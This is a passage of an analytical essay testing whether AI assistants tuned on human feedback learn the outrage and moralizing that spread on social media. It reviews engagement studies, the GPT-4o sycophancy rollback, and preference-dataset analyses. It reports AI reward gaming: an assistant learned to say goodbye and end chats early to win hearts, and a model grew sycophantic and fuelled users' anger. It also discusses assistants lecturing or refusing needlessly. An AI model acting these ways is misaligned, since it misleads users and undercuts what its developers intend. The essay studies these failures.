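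Engagement also doesn't always mean approval. Out-group words predicted more comments too, and some of those may come from the people under attack. Singh and colleagues classified 1.1 million replies to Democratic posts on X during the 2024 election campaign, and 66% came from accounts they labeled Republican. Shares are a better sign of agreement than comments, so shares should get more weight here.

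The platform's ranking also affects sharing, because people can only share what they see. A feed that promotes posts likely to attract engagement will turn a small preference among readers into a large difference in total shares. Suppose an out-group word makes each viewer 20% more likely to share a post, and the feed responds by showing the post to 40% more people. Total shares then rise by 68% (1.2 × 1.4 = 1.68), almost exactly the published effect, though readers' preference accounts for less than half of the rise. The 2021 study had no data on views, so it can't separate the effects of readers' preference and ranking.

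TikTok does publish view counts. *TikTok Rewards Divisive Political Messaging During the 2025 German Federal Election* (Solovev, Drolsbach and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 25,292 videos that German politicians and parties posted in the nine months before the vote. A language model coded each video for hostility toward an out-group, among other features. The regression gave each account its own baseline, which reduces the risk that the results only reflect hostile politicians having keener followers. Videos with hostility got 57% more shares, 49% more likes, 79% more comments and 37% more views. Dividing 1.57 by 1.37 gives roughly 14% more shares per view. This estimate is rough because it combines two separate regressions, but it suggests that most of the extra sharing came from the larger audience.

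Solovev and colleagues also ran the XYZ test on the videos' transcripts. The letter counts had effects close to zero and gave a worse fit.

### Experiments with headlines

These findings are all correlational. A party may attack its rivals on days when they have done something newsworthy, and the news might have spread anyway. To account for this, researchers need to compare different wordings of the same story.

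The website Upworthy produced such data by accident. As PsyPost's *A particular type of language boosts online news consumption, study suggests* explains, between January 2013 and April 2015 the site randomly assigned visitors to see different headlines for the same story and recorded how many of the people who saw each headline clicked on it. In *Negativity drives online news consumption*, Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) analyzed 22,743 of these experiments and found that each negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%.

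*Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption* (Rasmussen, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) studied negativity and group identity together in the same archive. The study covered 43,932 headlines, which readers saw about 164 million times. Click rates were 4.3% higher for headlines with negative language alone, 5.9% higher for those with identity language alone, and 9.9% higher for those with both.

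These increases are relative to a low click rate. Suppose a plain headline gets 150 clicks for every 10,000 times it appears. A negative one would get about 156, one with identity language about 159, and one with both about 165. The combined gain of 15 clicks is the sum of the separate gains of 6 and 9, which is what "additive" means here. If negativity and identity language had reinforced each other, the headline with both would have gained more than 15 clicks, perhaps reaching 180 in total.

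The additive result averages over every kind of group, but the effect depends heavily on whether the negativity is about the reader's own group or somebody else's. Negativity about out-groups raised clicks by 14.1%, while negativity about in-groups raised them by only 1.6%. In the example, that is 171 clicks compared with 152.

Random assignment removes many of the problems with the Facebook and Twitter data. The competing headlines were for the same story and shown to similar audiences, and no ranking algorithm decided which got more exposure. But Upworthy randomized whole headlines, and its editors didn't hold everything else constant when writing them, so a headline that blames a group may also be more specific, or reveal more of the plot, than its competitor. Clicking also differs from sharing because nobody sees you do it, and a person may click on an attack out of curiosity and never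 pass it on.

The biggest limit of the 14.1% result is that it comes from one website, a decade ago. *Rethinking the Negativity Bias Online* reports on more than 150,000 randomized headline tests at 398 news platforms. Negative language had no effect on average, though it helped on some sites and hurt on others. Five follow-up experiments with 8,369 participants linked the difference to what readers wanted. People looking for credible information suspected that negative wording was meant to manipulate them, and engaged less. The same wording could increase the appeal for people looking for enjoyment. These tests concerned negativity in general, not attacks on out-groups, so they don't contradict the 14.1%. But they make it risky to assume that other sites would get the same number, especially sites that people visit for reliable answers.

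The evidence on whether people share negative news more is observational. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* (2024) covers 95,282 articles from four American and British news sites and reports that users were 1.91 times more likely to share links to negative articles. The size of the difference varied by site and platform.

### Other countries and later years

The most direct replication outside the United States is *Social identity correlates of social media engagement*, which applied the same method to news sources in Ukraine, with Ukraine and Russia in place of the two parties. In the months before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, each out-group word was associated with 4% to 23% more engagement. Out-group words were the strongest predictor in three of the four datasets, but on pro-Russian Twitter they predicted engagement no better than in-group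 words. The effect was much smaller than in the United States, even though Ukraine and Russia were already in armed conflict.

After the invasion, the increase in engagement per out-group word among pro-Ukrainian sources fell from 16% to 7% on Facebook and from 23% to 6% on Twitter. Posts expressing solidarity with Ukrainians got 92% more engagement on Facebook and 68% more on Twitter, while hostility toward Russia made almost no difference. By then nearly everyone in the audience shared that hostility, so perhaps posts expressing it no longer stood out.

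Marks and colleagues looked for the same switch in American politics. Their data covered the attempt to assassinate Trump on July 13, 2024, and Joe Biden's withdrawal from the presidential race eight days later. The table shows their results beside those from Ukraine and Germany. The first row gives results per word, and the others compare posts with and without the feature.

| Setting | Out-group words or hostility | In-group words or solidarity |
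|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian news sources before the invasion | +4% to +23% | +4% to +16% |
| Pro-Ukrainian news sources after the invasion | about 0 | +68% to +92% |
| German politicians on TikTok (shares) | +57% | no clear change |
| US conservatives on Facebook, before the shooting | +43% | +36% |
| US conservatives, after the shooting | +20% | +53% |
| US liberals on Facebook, before the shooting | +47% | +20% |
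| US liberals, after Biden's withdrawal | +79% | +91% |

Among conservatives, posts expressing solidarity spread more than hostile ones after the shooting, but less again once Biden had withdrawn. The result for liberals is less clear, because solidarity posts spread much more than before but hostile posts spread no less, and the confidence intervals for the two overlap. A crisis on one side seems to make warmth toward that side spread more, without necessarily making attacks spread less.

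In-group language has also done better in calmer conditions. *Identity Collapse? (2023)*, a study of social media before Taiwan's 2024 presidential election, reports that engagement increased more for mentions of the in-group than for mentions of the out-group, although out-group mentions drew more anger. In Spain, according to PsyPost's *What spreads more efficiently on Twitter*, researchers found that users with many retweets posted almost nothing but praise for their own party. This finding compares different users, so it may partly reflect who they were. *Politicians' use of national identity rhetoric on social media* reports that when right-wing American and British politicians described their nation as exceptional and entitled, they got 34% more reposts than on their other posts. Left-wing politicians got no similar benefit.

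The most serious failure to replicate comes from Falkenberg, Zollo and colleagues (2024), in *Patterns of partisan toxicity and engagement*. They took every public tweet from one day in September 2022 and identified politically active users in nine countries, including the United States. Posts that mentioned a user from the opposing camp got fewer likes than posts that mentioned an ally. The difference was clear in every country except Canada. Highly toxic posts also got fewer likes than milder ones.

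Several things could explain the conflict with the 2021 results. The data recorded likes only ten minutes after each tweet appeared, when at least two thirds of tweets had none. Twitter may also have been hiding toxic posts. But I think the most likely explanation, judging from the two studies' designs, is that they measured different acts.

People who tag an opponent's account, often in a reply, are arguing with that person. The 2021 study mostly captured posts that denounced opponents to rally the poster's own followers, so attacks probably spread when the audience is already on the attacker's side.

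Platforms have also changed since 2020. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) reports that in 2021 Facebook stopped promoting political posts based on predicted comments and shares. The results from July 2024 show that hostility was still associated with more engagement on Facebook after that change. The same review cites an analysis of US senators' tweets from 2022 in which out-group words were again among the strongest correlates of sharing. The evidence is thinner for X under its current ownership, although Slashdot's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) describes a feed that still puts engagement first. Users are also spread across more platforms now. PsyPost's *New research uncovers a seemingly universal preference for lower quality news* reports that left-leaning news gets more engagement on Bluesky and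 Mastodon, whose users lean left or are neutral, so attacks that do well on one platform may fail on another.

### Direction, size and scope

When partisan accounts address their own followers in ordinary political times, posts about the other side reliably get more engagement, and hostile ones get more still. This pattern holds on both sides of American politics, and on Facebook, Twitter and TikTok. It doesn't hold reliably when their own group is in crisis, or when people address their opponents directly.

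Before 2020, each out-group word in an American politician's post went with about twice as many total shares, and each one in a news outlet's post with about 40% more. Both figures include whatever shares the feed added, so they don't measure how much more a reader likes an attack. The two estimates closest to a single reader's choice are 14% more shares per view on TikTok and 14.1% more clicks at Upworthy. Their agreement is partly luck, since the first is a rough correlation and the second comes from an experiment on clicks. People who rate a model's answers see each one without a feed to amplify it, so if their taste resembles that of social media users at all, the estimates of about 14% are the better guide.

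## How rating an answer differs from sharing a post

The second premise of the argument is that people who approve of a model's answer reward the same language as people who share a post. The best case for it is that likes and shares teach people to express outrage, and that people's taste for negative, emotional material seems to extend well beyond social media.

### Outrage learned from likes

Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021), in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, tested whether Twitter users express more outrage after others reward them for it. They collected the tweet histories of 7,331 users, 12.7 million tweets in all. About half were politically engaged users who had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation to the Supreme Court. The rest were less politically engaged and had tweeted about a passenger whom United Airlines forcibly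 removed from an overbooked plane. The team trained a classifier on 26,000 labeled tweets to identify outrage. A tweet counted as outrage if its author reacted to a perceived moral violation with an emotion such as anger or disgust, and blamed someone or wanted them punished.

The main regression predicted how much outrage a user expressed each day from the likes and shares their outrage had received the day before. It controlled for how much the user tweeted, their number of followers, their outrage over the past week and the feedback on their other tweets. When feedback for outrage doubled, for example from 5 likes and shares to 10, users expressed only 2% to 3% more outrage on their next day of tweeting. The effect was even smaller for people who had been tweeting for longer, perhaps because they had already learned what their followers liked.

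Reinforcement learning theory also predicts, more specifically, that behavior changes when a reward differs from what the learner expected. The team measured a user's expectation as their average feedback over the previous seven days. Feedback above that level was followed by more outrage the next day in both groups. Feedback below it was followed by less outrage in the Kavanaugh group but had no reliable effect in the other. Brady and colleagues suggest that people notice likes more easily than missing likes.

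Developers often train language models with a similar calculation. They compare an answer's reward with the reward expected for that prompt, and adjust the model to make the answer more likely if its reward was higher. The reward model thus has roughly the same role in training as the followers have for the Twitter user.

The team also ran two experiments, with 120 participants each, because tweet histories can't show that the likes caused the outrage. Participants scrolled through a feed of 12 tweets. Then, in each of 30 rounds, they chose an outraged or a neutral tweet to "post", trying to collect as many likes as possible. In the first experiment, outraged tweets earned more likes on average, and participants chose them more often as the rounds went on. Participants whose initial feed was three-quarters outrage favored outraged tweets from the first round, by odds of about five to one,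 and the likes changed their behavior less.

In the second experiment, participants earned more likes for whichever kind of tweet matched their feed, and those who got more likes for neutral tweets learned to post neutral tweets. These experiments support the idea that a learner picks up whatever its audience rewards, whether that is outrage or neutrality. But the researchers decided in advance what the likes would reward, so the experiments don't show whether people who rate a model's answers would reward outrage.

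*The Psychology of Virality* (Rathje and Van Bavel, 2025) reports that people pay more attention to negative and emotionally intense material and remember it better. Negative stories and gossip about moral failings also spread in ordinary conversation, where no platform promotes them. If this taste extends beyond social media, raters probably have it too.

### What people share and what they want

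The same review contains the main objection, which is that widely shared content is often not widely liked. Rathje and Van Bavel call this the "paradox of virality." In *People Think That Social Media Platforms Do (but Should Not) Amplify Divisive Content* (2023), Rathje and colleagues asked a nationally representative sample of 511 Americans what goes viral on social media and what should. Participants believed that divisive posts, moral outrage and misinformation go viral but shouldn't, and they wanted accurate, nuanced and educational material to spread instead. Rathje said in *Guilty as Charged*, an Association for Psychological Science podcast interview, that Republicans and Democrats differed very little.

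People can tell a survey that they favor nuance without having to act on it, though. Those who condemn "moral outrage" in general may also be thinking only of the other side's outrage, so judgments of particular posts are better evidence.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) collected such judgments in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users and recorded the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each user. The ranking favored tweets it predicted the user would engage with. For comparison, they also recorded the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. Each user then saw all of these tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it.

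The table shows how the ranked tweets differed from the newest ones, in standard deviations (a measure of how much tweets vary among themselves).

| Users' judgments | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The ranked tweets also contained more hostility toward an out-group (0.24 standard deviations) and left readers feeling worse about the other party (0.17). Twitter's tests had shown that this ranking made people spend more time on the site. So the ranking held people's attention with political tweets they would rather not have seen, although their dislike was mild compared with the increase in anger.

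Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each user by keeping the ten tweets, out of roughly twenty, that the user most wanted to see. These feeds contained less anger and hostility than Twitter's. But the drop in hostility came almost entirely from removing tweets that attacked the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's feeds.

When people judged tweets one at a time, with no audience, they generally rejected angry tweets but still chose ones that attacked their political opponents, which complicates the objection from the paradox of virality. Raters with strong political views might do the same when judging a model's answers. But the result comes from a small pool of tweets, half of which Twitter had picked for engagement, so participants had few civil tweets from the other side to choose from. The participants were also younger and more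 Democratic than Twitter users overall.

A newer study suggests that sharing may be closer to people's considered values than the paradox implies. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked American users of X how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and security. They used a language model to identify the values that posts expressed, and measured how well the two rankings of values agreed, on a scale from −1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order).

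| What the team compared with users' stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that X's ranking promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People mostly liked and reposted what fit their values, but their replies had almost no relation to those values. X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times as much weight as a predicted like, so its ranking may be learning mainly from arguments. Epstein and colleagues present this as a possible explanation that still needs a causal test, and their figures on personal engagement come from only 961 actions by 149 people. These figures don't mean that people value outrage, since a post can express outrage as well as a value someone holds. They do suggest that some of the gap between what spreads and what people want comes from the ranking,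 and that an individual repost is often a sincere endorsement.

### Attention, audience and silence

Rating still differs from sharing in several ways that affect how much outrage is rewarded. One is that a post has to compete for attention with everything else in a feed. Rathje and Van Bavel compare some of what people dwell on to a car crash they can't look away from. A rater comparing two answers, however, is supposed to read both, so an answer gains little by being hard to ignore.

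Another difference is the audience. People who share a moral-emotional post show their friends which side they are on, as the experiments on partisan sharing found, whereas a rater's choice goes into a dataset that the rater's friends will never see. A study of online petitions helps separate sharing something from supporting it. PsyPost reports that outrage brought in signatures by helping petitions spread, but was associated with fewer signatures once this extra exposure was accounted for. Phrases such as "we act now" didn't make posts spread further, but they were associated with more signatures. A rater who prefers an answer is probably more like someone who signs a petition than someone who shares it.

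However, removing the audience doesn't always favor milder language. Rathje and Van Bavel cite evidence that the material people share is more positive than what they read in private, perhaps because they want to make a good impression. A private rater has less reason to try to make one.

Rating and sharing also differ in who responds. Paid raters judge every pair of answers they receive, while most people who see a post do nothing. Rathje and Van Bavel cite an estimate that about 0.1% of Twitter users share about 80% of the misinformation on the site. A small group of enthusiasts can therefore make something look popular when most people dislike it.

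The way a developer collects ratings can change what a model learns. Suppose 1,000 people see two answers, one plain and one indignant, and 900 slightly prefer the plain answer while 100 love the indignant one. If the developer asks everyone to compare the two, the indignant answer wins only 10% of the time, and training will make indignation rarer. If the developer instead shows each answer separately and counts how many people press a heart button, the plain answer might get 5 hearts because it excites few people, and the indignant one 20, all from its enthusiasts. Training on those counts will make indignation more common, even though nobody's opinion has changed. A thumbs-down button would correct the error only if enough of the mildly annoyed majority used it.

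The last difference is that raters have written criteria for judging answers, while Twitter users have none for choosing what to retweet. If the criteria include accuracy and a respectful tone, raters have a reason to mark down an inflammatory answer even if they enjoyed it. But criteria that reward caution about harm can also encourage moralizing, because an answer with an unwanted lecture may look more careful than one without it.

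### From paid raters to clicks

Developers use several kinds of feedback, and some are much closer to sharing than others. The table puts the least similar first.

| Signal | Who gives it | What it has in common with sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons under written guidelines | Paid raters, on every pair they receive | Very little |
| Public votes on anonymous answers | Visitors to a testing site, on questions they ask themselves | No guidelines, and people choose to take part |
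| Thumbs up or a heart | The few users who press the button | No guidelines, and people respond only when they feel like it |
| Time spent | All users, whether or not they mean to give feedback | Rewards whatever holds attention |
| Clicks or votes from an audience | People who come across the text in a feed or forum | Text competes for attention, and a crowd decides what succeeds |

Public voting takes place on sites such as Chatbot Arena, where a visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. This still differs greatly from sharing a post, because the visitor has no followers to impress and sees both answers.

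The order is only approximate, since a click is as private as a thumbs up. The kind of text also matters. An aide who asks for a stump speech will judge it partly by how they expect a crowd to react, even though the rating is private.

Meta has used signals from the lower half of the table. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Meta's assistant on heart-shaped "Love" reactions. They argue that paid annotators who follow guidelines may not represent ordinary users. They chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. This links the third and fourth rows of the table, because a company can train on a button it chose for its connection with return visits.

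Only about 0.1% of messages received a heart. The team trained a reward model to predict the hearts, and added its score to the existing rewards for helpfulness and safety. They then randomly assigned users to one of three versions of the assistant, which differed only in how much weight training gave to hearts.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|
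| 0 | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

The assistant became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. It also learned to say goodbye too often, sometimes ending conversations that users hadn't finished. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive a heart, probably because people often react at the end of a pleasant chat. With the higher weight, the assistant's score for helpfulness fell by 16%.

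Hearts are nearly as easy to give as likes on social media, but people in this experiment used them to reward warmth rather than indignation. A heart is an odd response to an outraged answer, so the button itself may be biased against outrage. People also gave hearts mostly in conversations about personal writing, recommendations and companionship, where there was usually no opponent to be angry at. We can't tell from this experiment what users would reward in an argument about politics.

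*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how Meta trained a model to write ads that people click on. The developers compared past ads with the same image but different text, trained a reward model on the click rates, and then tuned the ad-writing model to score well. Because the reward was based on the audience's own clicks, we don't need to assume that raters resemble an audience.

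### The GPT-4o rollback

The best-known failure involving user feedback was OpenAI's April 25, 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The company began to withdraw the update three days later because the model had become noticeably sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that the update's combined changes weakened the influence of its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings probably increased the sycophancy because they can favor agreeable answers.

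This was an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so we can't attribute the whole failure to the thumbs ratings. The failure is still a useful example of how a signal that looks harmless alone can change a model's behavior when developers combine it with others.

Before the release, some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it. The company judged that trial partly by thumbs ratings and by which answers users preferred, which are close to the signal it had just added to training. If users reward flattery during training, they will probably reward it in a trial as well.

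The failure was excessive flattery, and OpenAI doesn't describe the model denouncing people or lecturing users. The episode is therefore not evidence that a thumbs-up button rewards the language that spreads on Twitter, and if anything, rewarding flattery should discourage lectures.

An agreeable model can provoke outrage when the user is already angry. OpenAI lists "fueling anger" among the effects of sycophancy, along with validating doubts and urging impulsive actions. Suppose a tenant complains that her landlord has kept her deposit, and the assistant replies that his conduct is disgraceful and she has every right to be furious. She may well press thumbs up. If the landlord then asks about the same dispute, the assistant may tell him that his tenant is being unreasonable. Both would end up angrier, even though the model doesn't consistently take one side.

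On social media, a politician or news outlet can draw the attention of thousands of people at once to a new target, whereas the anger that thumbs-up ratings reward is mostly the user's own. A model tuned on these ratings could therefore seem calm when a tester asks neutral questions but still inflame a quarrel that a user brings to it.

In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That August, in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI said it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users have done what they came for. It also tracks whether they return each day, week or month, which it treats as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Tracking return visits is different from training on them, but they are an ambiguous measure of success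 either way, since the tenant may come back because the assistant helped her recover her deposit or because it was the only one who agreed with her about the landlord.

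## What raters and reward models reward

Several large collections of ratings are public, so researchers can check directly whether raters favor moral lectures or anger. Raters who ask practical questions tend to reject answers that bring in ethics. Researchers can tell much less about how raters would judge anger, because the answers they compare rarely contain any.

### Finding out why an answer won

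*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for finding what raters reward without deciding in advance what to look for. An embedding model first converts each answer in a pair into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. Subtracting one list from the other gives a numerical description of how the two answers differ.

The team then trains a sparse autoencoder on these differences. This small neural network has to rebuild each difference from a few components, called features, in this case about four out of 32. Because it can use so few at once, each feature tends to represent one recognizable contrast, such as one answer having emojis and the other none.

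A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and writes a short label for it. To check the label, another model uses it to judge 300 other pairs, and the team keeps the label only if these judgments match the feature better than chance would. The last step is a logistic regression on the raters' choices:

P(rater prefers answer A) = σ(a + b × feature + c × difference in word count)

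Here σ(x) = exp(x)/(1 + exp(x)), which turns any number into a probability. The formula includes word count because raters often prefer longer answers, and adding a lecture makes an answer longer.

Movva and colleagues report each result as a change in win rate. A gain of 9 points means that when only one of two answers has the feature, that answer wins about 54.5% of the time and the other about 45.5%, a difference of 9 points.

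These results are correlations, so a feature may not be the reason an answer won. Movva and colleagues point out that a model can learn a correlation from the ratings either way.

The team applied the method to seven datasets after removing questions with objectively correct answers. On average, the features achieve 67% of a reward model's improvement over guessing when predicting choices. The figure ranges from 93% on Chatbot Arena to 30% on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's 2022 dataset of ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness.

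### Opinions on contested topics

PRISM is the dataset closest to political argument. Its demographically diverse raters discussed contentious subjects such as abortion and religion, and compared answers from 21 language models. Answers with a neutral, formal tone that avoided inflammatory or partisan language gained 9 points. Answers that asserted definitive opinions lost 8, but those that declined to give an opinion on a controversial topic lost 14. Movva and colleagues conclude that these raters want a model to engage with the subject in a balanced way.

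This is the opposite of what the argument from social media predicts, and tuning on such ratings should make inflammatory answers rarer.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because short labels can leave out much of what a feature captures. Two other PRISM features have nearly identical labels, both describing a neutral tone without personal opinions, yet one gained 5 points and the other lost 8. The second may mostly capture evasive answers, which PRISM raters strongly disliked. An informative answer gained 44 points over a refusal or a brief acknowledgment.

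Reddit is a useful comparison because its ratings are votes from an audience. The team kept pairs of human-written comments in which the preferred comment had at least ten upvotes and at least twice as many as the other. To compare datasets, they had a language model judge the same 12 features in 10,000 pairs from each. A critical stance that emphasizes harms and negative consequences helped a comment on Reddit but hurt an answer in Community Alignment, where raters hold conversations guided by their values and choose among four answers.

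Public votes are closer to sharing than recruited raters' comparisons are, so this difference fits the idea that signals closer to sharing reward harsher language. But a critical stance can emphasize negative consequences without expressing outrage, as when someone warns that a used car will soon need a new gearbox. Movva and colleagues describe the feature as the opposite of sycophancy. Reddit voters also didn't reward contempt in general, since curt, dismissive quips did slightly worse (3 points) than other comments.

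### Ethics nobody asked for

The full results include several features about moral judgment. The last column is the share of pairs in which the feature appears.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community Alignment | Gives practical suggestions and doesn't turn the question into ethics, philosophy or social critique | +36 | 24% |
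| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 | 13% |
| PRISM | Avoids moral or political judgments and controversial topics | +8 | 12% |
| HH-RLHF | Avoids expressing emotions or moral judgments | −5 | 11% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (a safety dataset) | Uses strongly evaluative, emotional language about the user's behavior or situation | +2 | 10% |
| Chatbot Arena | Gives detailed explanations and ethical reasoning where others keep to a short format | −2 | 7% |

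The Community Alignment results are the strongest evidence on moralizing. A gain of 36 points means the practical answer won about 68% of the time. The sustainability examples closely resemble the flight lecture. One user wanted stylish outfits for a formal event, and the losing answer put sustainability "at the forefront of fashion choices" and suggested renting or buying secondhand. Another asked for help building a first website, and the losing answer began with the environmental impact of being online.

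Movva and colleagues doubt that these raters object to environmentalism, since 75% describe themselves as centrist or left-leaning. More likely, sustainability was irrelevant to what the raters had asked.

The dislike of ethical detours was also widespread. The team estimated how much each feature's effect varies between raters, assuming a normal distribution. The practical answer without ethics has an average effect of 0.39 and a standard deviation of 0.22, which implies that only about 4% of raters lean toward the ethical version. The same calculation for sustainability gives about 10%.

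The figure of 36 points probably overstates the penalty for a moral aside, for two reasons. First, the feature combines practical suggestions with the absence of ethics, and raters like practicality by itself. A separate feature for actionable steps, as opposed to abstract advice about mindset, gained 17 points. Second, a single model wrote all four answers after being told to express "diverse values", which probably produced clumsier moral asides than an assistant would normally make. Raters may mind a single moral sentence at the end of a useful answer much less.

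In HH-RLHF, raters slightly disfavored answers that avoided emotions or moral judgments. In some of the prompts, users ask for help with violence or crime, where a moral objection may be part of a good answer. The label also combines emotion with morality, so raters may have been rewarding sympathy rather than moral judgment. The features explain ratings less well in HH-RLHF than in the other datasets.

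Of the features in the table, the one from PKU-SafeRLHF sounds most like a personal reproach, but its effect of 2 points is close to zero. Small effects in the table may be noise. Only 7 of 16 features clearly predicted choices in PKU-SafeRLHF and 7 of 22 in Chatbot Arena, compared with 29 of 31 in Community Alignment.

The method also can't separate an unwanted lecture from a moral judgment the user requested, because the autoencoder takes only the answers as input. We know the sustainability advice was out of place only because the researchers also read the prompts. Adding the prompts made little difference on average to how well the method predicted choices, though it did help on HH-RLHF.

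### How often the answers differ

*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) starts from a fixed list of 40 traits, including offensiveness and reinforcing the user's anger, which the first method didn't isolate. The researchers used a language model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) to label which answer in each pair showed a trait more, or that the two didn't differ on it. They then compared these labels with the raters' choices.

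They measure the result in three steps. Relevance is the share of pairs in which the model picked one answer as having more of the trait. Cohen's kappa measures how far the model's picks agree with the raters' choices beyond chance. Because chance agreement is 50% here, kappa is twice the win rate minus one, so it runs from −1, when the answer with more of the trait always loses, to +1, when it always wins. Multiplying the two gives the final measure:

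strength = kappa × relevance

In PRISM, for example, one answer included more ethical considerations than the other in 48% of pairs. That answer won about 64% of those pairs (kappa = 0.27), and the strength was 0.13.

Strength is useful for ranking the traits that matter most in a dataset. But a strength near zero can mean either that raters don't care about a trait or that the answers rarely differ in it. That distinction is crucial for outrage, so the table gives relevance and win rate separately. It covers Chatbot Arena, PRISM and MultiPref, a set of 10,000 pairs in which two experts and two non-experts rated each pair. The win rates are calculated from the published kappas.

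| The answer that ... | Chatbot Arena | MultiPref | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| includes more ethical considerations | differs in 19%, wins 49% | differs in 27%, wins 66% | differs in 48%, wins 64% |
| expresses more emotion | differs in 11%, wins 58% | differs in 10%, wins 72% | differs in 15%, wins 50% |
| is more offensive | differs in 1%, wins 87% | differs in 1%, wins 15% | differs in 2%, wins 29% |
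| reinforces the user's anger more | differs in under 0.5%, wins 60% | differs in under 0.5%, wins 50% | differs in 1%, wins 41% |

The first row seems to contradict Community Alignment, since answers with more ethical considerations won about two thirds of the time in MultiPref and PRISM. One likely reason is length, which Findeis and colleagues didn't control for. Longer answers won 68% of the time in MultiPref, 64% in PRISM and 58% on Chatbot Arena. Answers that add ethical considerations are usually longer, and in MultiPref and PRISM they did no better than longer answers in general. On Chatbot Arena they did worse than longer answers did, which suggests that visitors there mildly disliked the ethical content itself.

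The questions also differ. PRISM's raters were talking about contested values, so they often wanted to discuss ethical considerations. Someone who asks whether abortion is wrong invites an ethical answer, unlike someone who asks what to wear to a wedding.

The model's judgments add some uncertainty. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 101 pairs by hand. They agreed with the model 80% of the time on whether there was a difference, and when they and the model both saw one, they picked the same answer 88% of the time. The check covered ten traits, such as verbosity and politeness, but none of the four in the table.

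The second premise of the argument therefore looks wrong about moralizing in the cases that matter most. People with practical questions tend to reject answers that turn to ethics, and where raters seem to favor ethical content, the topic or length of the answer could explain it. If tuned assistants do lecture their users, the more plausible cause is that they learn to object to harmful requests and then also object where they shouldn't. A preference among raters for lectures on everyday questions is probably not the cause.

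### Cheer, insults and anger

Answers that express more emotion often win, but most of that emotion appears to be cheerful. In MultiPref, more emotional answers won 72% of the time, friendlier ones 71%, and more enthusiastic ones 73%.

Arena's *Sentiment Control*, an analysis from April 2025, shows the same preference for warmth. Arena ranks models by visitors' votes on Chatbot Arena and wanted to separate the quality of answers from the appeal of their tone. It used a language model to sort answers into five categories of tone, from very negative to very positive, then added these categories and the number of emojis to the regression that produces its rankings. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%.

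One result does suggest that anger could win votes. Answers in Arena's "very negative" category, which includes angry, sarcastic and strongly dismissive ones, beat neutral answers 54% of the time and mildly negative answers 65% of the time, though mildly negative answers lost to neutral ones.

Arena suggests that this happens because some users ask for abuse, with prompts such as "Roast me". Neutral and timid answers will both disappoint someone who wants a roast, which would explain the pattern. Arena didn't test this by removing such prompts. If the explanation is right, a reward model that takes the prompt into account should learn to favor savage answers when users want them, without favoring anger in general.

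The results for offensive answers are more extreme, with these answers winning 87% of the time on Chatbot Arena but only 15% in MultiPref. The Arena figure comes from just 70 of 10,000 pairs, though this is enough to rule out an even split. An answer that refuses a crude request is almost always the less offensive of the two, so Arena voters may have been choosing the answer that did what they asked. Movva and colleagues found that refusing was the feature Arena voters disliked most, at −31 points, and that in the clearest cases the winning answer was often sexual or otherwise harmful.

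Arena voters also favored answers that reinforced the user's beliefs. The more reinforcing answer won 68% of the time on Chatbot Arena, 57% in PRISM and 50% in MultiPref, although the answers differed in this respect in at most 8% of pairs. An answer that agreed with the angry tenant about her landlord would reinforce her beliefs in this way.

Raters' preferences about anger, however, are hard to measure, because fewer than one pair in 200 on Chatbot Arena and in MultiPref had one answer that reinforced the user's anger more than the other. With 50 such pairs, a win rate has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, so the 60% measured on Chatbot Arena is compatible with voters liking such answers, disliking them or not caring.

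### From ratings to reward models

The third premise is that reward models learn what raters prefer. Movva and colleagues tested this for refusals by training a reward model on Chatbot Arena votes and giving it safety questions from RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark. It chose the right answer only 8.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Reversing the votes on 1,000 of the answer pairs raised its accuracy to 46%, so the low score came largely from the voters' preference for harmful answers over refusals. A reward model can therefore learn a bias that its developers don't want, at least when the bias is as strong as this one.

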